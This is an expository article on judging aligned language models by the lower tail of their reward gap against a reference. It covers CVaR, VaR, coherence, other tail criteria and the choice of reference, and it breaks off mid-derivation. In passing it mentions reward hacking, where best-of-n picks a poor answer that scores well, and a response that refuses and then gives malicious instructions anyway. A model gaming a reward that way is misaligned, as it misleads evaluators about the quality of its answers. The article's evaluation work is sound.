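# Judging a language model by the lower tail of its reward gap: conditional value-at-risk and related criteria

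## Background: how a model's answers are scored against a reference

Alignment is a later stage of training that adjusts a language model's answers towards what people want. To check whether an alignment step has worked, developers take a set of prompts, collect one answer to each from the adjusted model and another from a baseline, and score both. The difference between the two scores is the reward gap. Most evaluations report the average score, the average gap, or the share of prompts on which the adjusted model scored higher. Tail criteria cover only the cases where it did worst. The main one is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average gap over, say, the worst tenth of outcomes.

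### Prompts, responses and reward models

A prompt, written x, is the text a user sends, and a response, written y, is the whole text the model returns. A model is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) uses "Who is Barack Obama?" as an example of x and writes the model as p(y|x), with probabilities that add up to 1 for each prompt. (Many authors write π instead of p, for "policy", the term in reinforcement learning.) Because each prompt has a distribution of possible responses, the same model can answer the same prompt well one time and poorly another.

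Comparing responses requires a numerical score. For some tasks, software can produce one by running the code or checking the sum. *RubricHub* (2026) describes how such checkable outcomes have become training signals, and how written marking schemes (rubrics) serve a similar purpose for open-ended tasks. Most everyday requests have no such check, so developers fit a reward model, a second network that is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single score r(x, y).

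People supply comparisons between responses, not these scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response.

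The bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick either response. If y₁ leads by 1 point, the judge picks it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, dispreferred)) over the pairs. This loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores far higher than the other and large when it scores far lower.

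Only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is meaningful, as the log odds that one is preferred to the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes the stronger point that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could score every answer about tax five points above every answer about cooking and fit the comparisons just as well, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. The best argument for working with gaps is that subtracting one score from another on the same prompt removes this arbitrary constant.

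Bradley–Terry makes a fairly strict assumption about people's preferences. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives a small example: if judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, they must prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778. In general, for any three responses, the log odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A must sum to zero. Circular preferences break this rule, but *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that consistently ordered preferences can break it too, and that a bigger network does not help. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with about 70% accuracy. The learned score is therefore a proxy reward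 for the quality that developers care about, the true reward, and errors in the proxy can do particular damage in the tail.

*CDRRM* (2026) reports a shift from scalar reward models towards generative ones, which write a critique or a chain of reasoning as part of the evaluation. Evaluators can compute a gap from any numerical score, but they can interpret it as log odds only for Bradley–Terry scores.

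### Three ways to produce the selected response

The selected response is the answer that the deployed system gives. It is compared with a reference response, which usually comes from the reference model, the model before the alignment step. Often the reference model has so far learned only to imitate good sample answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers sample responses to a set of training prompts, score them with the reward model, and change the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The objective to maximise is

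E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new one favours responses that the reference model would seldom give. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Developers pay that price because the reward model learned from responses much like the reference model's, and its scores become less trustworthy elsewhere. The first term is an average, so a rare and terrible response costs the objective only its small share. RLHF is by now one stage among several: Lambert's account of 2026 training recipes puts it beside reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and the merging of specialist models into one.

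Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective and showed that, at its optimum, the reward equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the preference data can train the language model directly, using the same loss as before with the log ratio in place of the score. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, as measured against the reference model. Wills and colleagues observe that both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves, and that the lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones no labeller saw. Since DPO trains no scoring model, anyone who wants a gap for a DPO-trained system normally has to use a scoring model from another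 source.

Best-of-n draws n candidate responses from the reference model, scores each with the proxy reward, and returns the highest-scoring one, without any training of the language model. With n = 1, it is the reference model. Each prompt requires n generations and n scorings, but the gain can be large. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured the mean gap on a summarisation task and a safety task. They found that best-of-n came close to the highest value possible for a given KL divergence, while DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. At the largest divergences, though, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 candidates per prompt. It also relies heavily on the proxy. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, explain that when n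 is large, the winning candidate may be a poor response that scores well, a failure known as reward hacking.

### The reward gap

For one prompt x, the reward gap is

G = r(x, selected response) − r(x, reference response)

A higher gap is better, and zero means that the selected response is as good as the reference.

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The aligned system answers, "Three or four days, if it went in soon after cooking," and the reward model scores this 2.1. The reference model answers, "About two weeks in a sealed box," which scores 0.9. The gap is 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2, and under the Bradley–Terry model a labeller would prefer the aligned system's answer about 77% of the time. Adding five points to the score of every answer about rice would leave the gap at 1.2. Swapping the two systems' answers would change it to −1.2.

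Because of the subtraction, the gap measures only how good an answer is relative to the reference. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a response that opens with a refusal and then supplies the malicious instructions anyway. This response is unacceptable, though it may well beat one that supplies the instructions immediately. They raise this case against win rates, but it applies equally to the gap, which can be positive even when both answers are harmful.

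### Mean reward, mean gap and win rate

Mean reward is the average of r(x, selected response) over the test prompts. It doesn't include the baseline, so a mean reward of 2.3 is only meaningful compared with another mean reward from the same reward model on the same prompts.

The mean gap summarizes the comparison in one number, the mean reward of the selected responses minus the mean reward of the reference responses. A mean gap of zero means the two averages are equal, but it doesn't show how much the individual gaps vary. For example, one gap of −5 and five gaps of +1 have a mean of zero, as do six gaps of zero.

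Win rate is the share of prompts with a positive gap, plus half the share with a gap of zero. It keeps the sign of each gap and drops the size. In practice, a judge rather than a reward model often picks the winner. In a typical evaluation, from *MixDPO* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo chose between the trained model's response and an SFT baseline's on 425 held-out examples per dataset. On a summarisation dataset, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) reports expected win rates, counting draws as half, of 62.9% for a base model and 73.5% for best-of-n with 64 candidates. Both papers compare responses with one another, so their figures describe the gap rather than the reward, but the 73.5% does not show how badly best-of-n lost when it lost.

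Researchers disagree about which of these summaries should be the main one. Zhang and Ranganath prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, both rises with the probability that judges prefer the response and weights each case by how often it occurs. The mean gap meets both requirements if Bradley–Terry holds, because it is then an average of log odds. Sriraman and Block argue that if people only ever supply comparisons, it is unclear that any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. Monteiro Paes and colleagues favour expected reward over win rate, because a response can win when both answers are bad.

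Tail criteria are hard to reconcile with the first two positions. They fail Zhang and Ranganath's second requirement by design, because they weight a case by how bad it is as well as by how common it is. That is a defect for someone who wants to know which model people prefer overall, but much less clearly so for someone who has to answer for the worst responses. The scepticism about numerical rewards is harder to dismiss. An average over the worst gaps, like the mean gap, depends on the spacing of the scores, so stretching the reward scale can change it without changing the winner of any comparison.

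Two invented systems, tested on the same ten prompts against the same reference responses, show what the usual summaries leave out.

| | Ten gaps, worst to best | Mean gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | −0.6, −0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| System B | −4.9, −0.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 0.5 | 80% |

Systems A and B have the same mean reward gap and the same win rate. Their mean rewards also match, since both are compared with the same reference responses. But a labeller would prefer the reference response about 65% of the time on System A's worst prompt and over 99% of the time on System B's.

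Replacing the reward model with human judges would make the problem worse, because the win rate would then favor System B, the system with the disastrous answer. Judges do not always pick the higher-scoring response. Under Bradley–Terry, they pick the selected response with probability σ(G), and averaging this over the ten prompts gives a win rate of about 62% for System A and 67% for System B. Because σ is nearly flat at its ends, the drop from −0.6 to −4.9 lowers System B's expected wins by only about a third of one comparison. System B more than makes up for this by being slightly better at each of the other nine ranks.

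An evaluator with only these summaries would have no reason to pick System A, and would have some reason to pick System B if the judges were human. The next question is what changes when evaluators summarise only the worst gaps.

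## Conditional value-at-risk and other measures of the lower tail

Averaging only the worst gaps distinguishes the two systems. Over the worst two of their ten prompts, System A's gaps average −0.5 and System B's average −2.5. These averages are the systems' conditional value-at-risk at a tail fraction of 0.2. The measure comes from finance, where analysts use it to measure portfolio losses, so much of the mathematics needs a change of sign before it applies to the reward gap.

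### Definitions

Write α for the tail fraction, the share of worst outcomes under study, and F(z) for the probability that the gap G is at most z. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of the gap, the point where the worst α of outcomes begins:

VaR_α(G) = the smallest z for which F(z) ≥ α

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average gap over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When no single value of G has positive probability, CVaR is the average of the gaps at or below VaR.

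The examples below use these twenty gaps, sorted from worst to best and treated as the whole distribution (as a sample, twenty would leave a large sampling error):

−4, −2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.8, 2, 2, 2.5, 3, 3

The 20 gaps add up to 15, so the mean is 0.75. At α = 0.1 the tail contains two gaps, −4 and −2, so VaR is −2 and CVaR, the average of the two, is −3. At α = 0.25 the tail contains five gaps, which add up to −7.5, so CVaR is −1.5.

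Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, distinguish VaR from CVaR by what a risk manager wants to know. VaR is the smallest loss among the worst tenth of cases, and CVaR is the average loss among them. If the worst gap in the example were −40 instead of −4, VaR would still be −2, but CVaR would drop from −3 to −21.

Whole numbers of outcomes make this easy. At α = 0.125 the tail holds two and a half gaps, so the third-worst counts at half weight: (−4 − 2 − 0.5)/2.5 = −2.6. The shortcut for continuous distributions goes wrong here. VaR is now −1, and the three gaps at or below it average −2.33, but they make up 15% of the outcomes and not 12.5%. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a formula that takes the excess out again:

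CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) · { E[G · 1(G ≤ v)] − v · (P(G ≤ v) − α) }, with v = VaR_α(G)

The factor 1(G ≤ v) equals 1 when the gap is at or below v and 0 otherwise. With v = −1, the formula gives (−0.35 + 0.025)/0.125 = −2.6. The correction matters because reward gaps often have ties, such as a cluster at exactly zero when both models return the same short answer.

Terminology and signs vary a good deal between papers. Acerbi and Tasche call the corrected quantity expected shortfall, and avoid the word "conditional" because the quantity is not always a conditional average. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, uses "CVaR" for the uncorrected shortcut. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, also define CVaR by the shortcut, which can fail under their assumption that the set of possible responses is finite, but the formula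 they optimise is correct. They also use G differently, for the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so their results concern the reward and not the reward gap.

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), the standard source for optimising CVaR, uses losses, where the bad tail is the upper one. Its β is a confidence level such as 0.90 or 0.95, so the tail fraction is 1 − β, and its α is a threshold on the loss. A CVaR of 3 at β = 0.90 in that paper corresponds to a gap CVaR of −3 at a tail fraction of 0.1.

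### Three formulas for CVaR

CVaR has three common formulas, each useful for a different job. One of them averages the lowest quantiles:

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(G) du

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, state conditional value-at-risk at level α as the integral of VaR_u from 0 to α, divided by α, with higher values better. This form needs no separate correction when α falls partway through a step. In the example, VaR_u is −4 for u up to 0.05, −2 from there to 0.10, and −1 from there to 0.15. Integrating up to 0.125 covers the first two steps and half of the third, which gives −0.325, and dividing by 0.125 gives −2.6.

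Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with the signs changed, turns CVaR into the answer to a maximisation problem:

CVaR_α(G) = max over η of { η − E[(η − G)₊]/α }

Here (z)₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and η is a trial threshold. The expression starts with η and subtracts a penalty for every gap that falls short of η, scaled up by 1/α. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount and subtracts P(G < η)/α times as much, so the expression increases as long as less than α of the outcomes lie below η. The best threshold is therefore VaR, where the expression equals the tail average. With the twenty gaps and α = 0.1, the expression is −3.5 at η = −3, −3 at both η = −2 and η = −1, and −3.75 at η = 0.

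The expression is flat between −2 and −1 because exactly a tenth of the outcomes lie below any threshold in that range, so the α-quantile isn't unique. The definition above gives −2, whereas converting Rockafellar and Uryasev's loss-form VaR would give −1. CVaR is −3 under either convention.

This is the formula to use for training because it requires no sorting and no prior knowledge of VaR. The expression is concave in η, so any local maximum over η is also the global maximum. Rockafellar and Uryasev reduced the problem to linear programming for a portfolio and a finite sample of returns. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to a language model. A second network predicts η from the prompt and the chosen tail fraction, and training adjusts both networks to increase the value of the expression.

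The remaining formula treats CVaR as a worst case over changes in how often things happen:

CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of E[ξG], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

The weight ξ multiplies the probability of each outcome. An imaginary adversary chooses the weights to make the mean as low as possible, provided that no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely and the probabilities still add up to 1. Each of the twenty gaps starts with a probability of 0.05. At α = 0.1 the adversary can raise any of them to 0.5, and gets the lowest mean, −3, by putting 0.5 on −4 and 0.5 on −2. At α = 0.125 the cap is 0.4, so the adversary puts 0.4 on −4, 0.4 on −2 and the remaining 0.2 on −1, for a mean of −2.6.

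It is easy to see why this agrees with the average of the lowest quantiles: the adversary fills up the worst outcomes in order until the probability runs out. The link with the maximisation takes one line. For any threshold η and any permitted weights ξ,

E[ξG] = η − E[ξ(η − G)] ≥ η − E[(η − G)₊]/α

because ξ is never negative and never exceeds 1/α. So no threshold can give a value above any permitted reweighted mean. The two sides meet when η is VaR and the weights are the adversary's best ones, and the maximum on one side must then equal the minimum on the other.

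The reweighting formula also makes CVaR a lower bound on the mean gap when real use differs from the test prompts by a limited amount. If the CVaR at 0.1 is −3, the mean gap cannot fall below −3 under any change of traffic that makes no outcome more than ten times as common. Rigter and colleagues, who apply CVaR to the total reward of a planning system and not to a gap, show that the adversary can split this factor between two sources of uncertainty, as long as the product stays within the limit. For a language model with a limit of ten, a prompt could become five times as common and one of its bad responses twice as likely. The guarantee does not cover outcomes that had no probability under the test distribution, such as a new kind of request, because reweighting cannot create them.

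### From the mean to the worst case

The tail fraction α sets how pessimistic the criterion is. At α = 1, the tail is the whole distribution and CVaR is the mean, 0.75 in the example. The reweighting formula gives the same answer because a cap of 1 prevents the adversary from changing the weights. As α shrinks, the cap rises, and once α is 0.05 or less, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst gap, so CVaR is −4. For a distribution with no lower bound, such as the normal, CVaR falls without limit as α approaches zero.

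CVaR never decreases as α grows, and Acerbi and Tasche prove that it changes continuously, whereas VaR can jump. In the example, raising α from 0.10 to 0.11 moves VaR from −2 to −1, but CVaR only from −3 to −2.82. This continuity should reassure an evaluator who has no strong reason to prefer 10% to 11%. A stricter test, second-order stochastic dominance, compares the CVaR of two systems at every α.

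### Coherence, and how VaR fails it

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. In reward form, with ρ for the criterion and G and H for two gaps, they are:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If G is at least as high as H in every case, ρ(G) ≥ ρ(H) |
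| Superadditivity | ρ(G + H) ≥ ρ(G) + ρ(H) |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(hG) = hρ(G) for any h > 0 |
| Translation | ρ(G + a) = ρ(G) + a for any constant a |

When the properties are stated for losses, the inequality in the second row reverses and the property becomes subadditivity, which means the risk of a combined portfolio is at most the sum of the risks of its parts. This formalizes the advice to diversify. CVaR has all four properties for both discrete and continuous distributions. VaR has all of them except superadditivity.

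Acerbi and Tasche show the failure with two bonds that never default together, and the example carries over to gaps. Suppose a reward is the sum of an accuracy score and a safety score. The accuracy gap is −10 on 6% of prompts, and the safety gap is −10 on a different 6%. Each gap is zero on all other prompts. At α = 0.1 the VaR of each component is 0, because fewer than 10% of its gaps are negative. But 12% of the total gaps are −10, so the VaR of the total is −10, which is below the sum of the components' VaRs. A team that checked the VaR of each component separately would find no problem. CVaR is −6 for each component and −10 for the total, which is above the components' sum of −12, as superadditivity requires.

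How much this should worry a language-model evaluator is debatable. Banks routinely merge portfolios, whereas an evaluator often has a single score and nothing to add to it. The property is directly useful when rewards have several components, or when the gap for a conversation is the sum of the gaps for its turns. For a single score, a simpler and better argument against VaR is that it ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are.

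### Why bank regulators changed measures

Finance had this argument first. In 2001 Acerbi and Tasche wrote that essentially all banks and regulators had adopted VaR as best practice, even though it fails a basic test of a risk measure. In a talk abstract with the same title as the 1999 paper, *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath complains that VaR can discourage diversification and gives a firm no way to allocate risk limits among its activities. Acerbi and Tasche give the example of a bank with several branches. When risk is measured by VaR, a regulator who finds that each branch holds enough capital for its own risk cannot conclude that the bank as a whole does.

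A workable replacement for value-at-risk (VaR) took a few years to develop. Rockafellar and Uryasev developed a method for optimising conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) for continuous distributions. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to discrete distributions, which arise from scenarios and finite samples. Acerbi and Tasche argued that any bank with a VaR system could switch to CVaR with almost no extra computation.

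The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall in 2012, after the financial crisis. Superadditivity was a lesser concern than the fact that VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond the threshold could be, so a bank could take on the risk of rare, enormous losses without raising its capital requirement. The Committee's 2016 standard for market risk replaced VaR at the 99% level with expected shortfall at 97.5%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations beyond the mean, so the change mainly affects positions with heavier tails.

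The Committee kept VaR for backtesting, the routine comparison of a bank's risk figures with its later losses. Checking a quantile only requires counting the days when losses exceeded it, while an average over the tail is harder to check.

### Other criteria

Several other criteria also give weight to bad outcomes, but they are sensitive to different changes in the gaps. The table gives the value of each criterion for the original twenty gaps, with only the worst gap lowered from −4 to −8, and with only one of the two best gaps raised from 3 to 13.

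| Criterion | Original | Worst gap −8 | Best gap 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Probability that G < 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| VaR at 0.1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.90 | −1.77 | −1.87 |
| Entropic measure, β = 1 | −1.28 | −5.01 | −1.28 |
| Half the mean plus half of CVaR at 0.1 | −1.13 | −2.23 | −0.88 |

The probability that G is below zero, like the win rate, ignores the size of a loss to the reference. This is an advantage when the evaluator doesn't trust the size of differences between reward scores. The measure suits cases where any shortfall from the reference counts as a failure. For VaR, the evaluator instead fixes the probability and finds the corresponding gap.

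The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation is easy to compute, and for a normal distribution it equals CVaR if the multiple is chosen correctly. At level 0.1, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formulas for the normal case, converted to gaps, put VaR 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and CVaR 1.755 below it. The twenty gaps have a standard deviation of 1.65, so the normal formula gives a CVaR of −2.15. Their actual CVaR is −3, because their lower tail is longer than a normal one.

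A more serious objection is that the standard deviation penalises unusually good results as well as bad ones. In the last column of the table, one gap improves by 10 points and none gets worse, yet the criterion falls from −0.90 to −1.87. This violates monotonicity, the least controversial of the four properties.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) partly defend the use of the mean minus k standard deviations in *DARC*, a method for choosing among candidate responses when raters disagree. They apply these criteria to the spread of rewards across raters, not to the reward gap. They show that the mean minus k standard deviations is a lower bound on the worst mean among distributions close to the observed one, where closeness depends on the squared relative change in each probability. The bound is exact only if the weights that would achieve it, 1 − k(G − mean)/(standard deviation), are never negative.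 With k = 1, the gap of 13 in the set would need a weight of about −2.8, which no distribution can have. They do not claim that the standard deviation is equivalent to a measure of tail risk.

Their main criterion is the entropic measure:

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]

The exponential makes bad gaps count far more than good ones, and β > 0 controls how much more. (This β is neither the KL coefficient in RLHF nor a confidence level.) For the twenty gaps, the measure is about 0.60 at β = 0.1, −1.28 at β = 1 and −3.70 at β = 10, so like CVaR it runs from the mean to the worst case. Zou and colleagues prove that the measure equals the lowest value of E_Q[G] + KL(Q ‖ P)/β over alternative distributions Q, where P is the actual distribution. The adversary choosing Q has no fixed cap here, but the KL term penalizes every departure from P. At β = 1, the adversary's best choice raises the probability of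 the −4 outcome from 5% to 76%.

This makes the entropic measure extremely sensitive to the far tail. Lowering the worst gap by 4 points reduced CVaR by 2 and the entropic measure by 3.73. If very bad gaps are not rare enough, E[exp(−βG)] is infinite and the entropic measure has no finite value, whereas CVaR is finite as long as the negative part of the gap has a finite mean.

The entropic measure also depends on the unit of reward. Doubling every gap in the example nearly quadruples the measure, from −1.28 to −5.03, so it lacks positive homogeneity (and this case also breaks superadditivity). Zou and colleagues count it as an advantage that adding a constant to every reward shifts the measure by that constant. Such constants already cancel in the reward gap, but the scale does not, so an evaluator comparing results from two reward models would have to readjust β for each. The tail fraction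 α has no units and needs no such adjustment.

Spectral measures generalise CVaR by letting the evaluator choose how much each quantile counts:

∫₀¹ φ(u) · VaR_u(G) du

Acerbi proves that such a measure is coherent exactly when the weights φ(u) are non-negative, never increase as u goes from worst to best, and integrate to 1. He writes that a coherent measure "assigns bigger weights to worse cases". The mean gives every quantile a weight of 1, while CVaR gives 1/α to those in the tail and 0 to the rest. VaR is not coherent because it puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on the worse ones.

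CVaR weights all gaps in the tail equally and ignores the rest. If all eighteen gaps outside the tail fell to −2, the mean would drop from 0.75 to −2.1, but CVaR at 0.1 would still be −3. For someone who cares about such differences, Acerbi suggests a spectral measure that keeps some weight on every quantile. The last row of the table uses the simplest version, which gives each of the worst two gaps a weight of 0.275 and each of the other eighteen a weight of 0.025. This measure responds to both altered gaps in the right direction.

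A spectral measure requires the evaluator to choose a whole weighting curve, whereas CVaR requires only one number. Acerbi holds that finance offers no natural choice of curve, and that the curve expresses a personal attitude to risk. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, treat this freedom as a benefit, because a medical system may need near-zero tolerance for harmful outputs where a general assistant does not. They apply spectral measures to a learned cost of harmful responses, not to the reward gap, and their weights increase towards the upper quantiles because a high cost is bad. CVaR's single parameter is easier to defend to people outside the evaluation team, because they can understand "the worst tenth of outcomes" without mathematics.

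## Building the gap: choice of reference, pairing and level of averaging

The twenty gaps in the previous section were given. In a real evaluation, the evaluator has to choose the reference, decide how to pair its responses with the selected ones, and decide whether to average repeated responses before or after measuring the tail. The pairing and the order of averaging don't affect the mean gap, but either can change CVaR a great deal.

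### What a negative gap means

| Source of the reference response | Meaning of a negative gap | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model before alignment | Alignment made this answer worse | Whether either answer is acceptable |
| Currently deployed model | The update would make this answer worse for existing users | Whether the old answer served them well |
| Human writer | The system did worse than this writer | How good the writer was |
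| Best available answer | A better answer was available | Whether the system's answer did any harm |

The model before alignment is a suitable reference for a developer who wants to know what the alignment step did. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses this reference and defines risk as the probability that a tuned policy underperforms it. This is the probability of a negative gap, calculated over whole policies rather than single responses. In one test with GPT-2, the risk was 0.29 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.05 after fine-tuning that accounted for the reward model's variance. However, most users have never used the pre-alignment model, so an improvement over it matters little to them.

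They do know the deployed model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open-weight models to find "negative flips", questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125 of the problems analysed, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips when the update's average gain is small.

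If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a negative flip is a gap of −1. If at least a fraction α of the questions show no improvement, CVaR is minus the share of flips divided by α, with a floor of −1. Twelve flips in 164 problems would give a CVaR of −0.73 at α = 0.1. Sheng and Lu also tried sending high-risk questions back to the old model, which sets the gap on those questions to zero.

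A human-written reference is one fixed text, so it adds no sampling noise. But the model's answer may be worse than a pharmacist's and still better than anything the user would have found alone, or better than a hurried labeller's and still poor. The reward model may also score human prose less reliably if it learned mainly from model output.

If the reference is the best available answer and the selected response is one of the candidates, the gap can never be positive. Nearly every answer falls short, and CVaR measures how much quality the system missed in its worst cases. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to this kind of reference, which is used in much of the theory on misaligned agents. An agent can fall well below the best achievable performance and still leave everyone better off, so a bound on the shortfall can't distinguish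 a mediocre agent from a harmful one. They study an agent that acts in the world over a long period and define performance as its expected total reward, so their results concern averages rather than tails.

They propose the baseline value instead, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below it is detrimental. That still puts a robot that knocks over a vase in the same class as one that destroys a city, so they add a lower marker, the orthogonal value. This is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a Minecraft world of random blocks where a player had spent months building a town. It is far worse than the baseline but far better than what a malicious agent would bring about. With V for performance, V_base for the baseline value and V_orth for the orthogonal value, performance is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and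 1, if

V − V_base ≤ −η · (V_base − V_orth)

The left side is a gap, and the right side gives it a scale. In the small grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with performance 7.7 is merely detrimental, but one with performance 3.9 has removed half the value people had.

Marklund and colleagues also consider references that the analyst chooses freely, as in one existing definition of reward hacking. They object that doing worse than a good reference need not be harmful, and that a single reference can't show how bad a shortfall is. Both criticisms apply to the reward gap. For a chat assistant, "no agent" means whatever the user would have done without it, such as asking a nurse or giving up, and evaluators seldom have that answer to score. Once people rely on the deployed model, it is probably the nearest substitute.

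With a poor reference, by contrast, the gap can be positive even when both answers are harmful, and such a prompt usually stays out of the tail. Changing the tail fraction can't fix this. The evaluator needs to check the selected response on its own, or use a reference that is acceptable on the prompts that matter.

The choice of reference can also change which system ranks first. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ranked 22 models by their win rates against a single reference, using each model in turn as the reference, and compared each ranking with one built from all possible pairings. With a mid-level model, Gemma 3 27B, as the reference, the rank correlation was 0.957. With o3, the strongest model in the set, it fell to 0.818, because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts and those prompts could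 not distinguish between the others. The choice of a common reference doesn't affect a ranking by mean gap, since the reference subtracts the same amount from every system's mean reward, but it can affect a ranking by CVaR because the reference helps to determine which prompts fall in the tail.

### Why the subtraction has to be prompt by prompt

Bradley–Terry training, as Rafailov and colleagues pointed out, leaves a separate constant free for every prompt. Take any reward r and any function c of the prompt alone, and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two answers to the same prompt,

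r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The training loss is therefore the same for r and r′, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition. The reward gap is a difference of this kind, so it and every tail criterion computed from it are the same under r and r′.

Raw rewards pooled across prompts have no such protection. Suppose the selected response scores 1 on prompt A, where the reference scores 3, and 0.5 on prompt B, where the reference scores 0. The worst half of the raw rewards is prompt B. If we subtract 5 from every score on prompt A, which no comparison could detect, the worst half becomes prompt A. The gaps are −2 on prompt A and 0.5 on prompt B both before and after the shift, so the worst half of the gaps remains prompt A.

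The effect could be large in real reward models. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored rated responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset with six open reward models. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the scores, but for essentially none of the variation in human ratings on the same prompts. The worst tenth of such raw scores would consist largely of answers to prompts that the reward model scores low, including good answers.

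Their main experiment used an older dataset, HelpSteer. They kept the top 30% of responses to 378 prompts, first by raw score and then by score after subtracting the mean score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt. Subtraction lowered the human helpfulness ratings of the selected set for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. About a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's human ratings is between prompts, meaning that some prompts drew better answers than others, and subtracting the reference mean removed that information.

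The two models hurt most by subtracting the per-prompt constants were among the three that had learned from comparisons alone. This doesn't fit the theory well, because if the constants were arbitrary in practice, subtracting them should have helped all three. The training loss doesn't determine the constant, but the trained network evidently doesn't end up with a random one.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski were choosing training data from the top of the distribution, so their result does not show that the gap ranks models badly in the lower tail. It does show that the gap misses prompts that both models answer badly, since the gap on those prompts is near zero however much they matter to the user. An evaluator who trusts the reward model's prompt-level scores, or has human ratings to check them against, therefore has reason to report the lower tail of the raw rewards as well.

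### The tail of a difference

A study may report the CVaR of each model's rewards without reporting the gap. It is tempting to subtract one figure from the other, but the result is too favourable. Write S for the selected response's reward and R for the reference response's reward, so that S = G + R. Superadditivity gives

CVaR_α(S) ≥ CVaR_α(G) + CVaR_α(R)

and therefore

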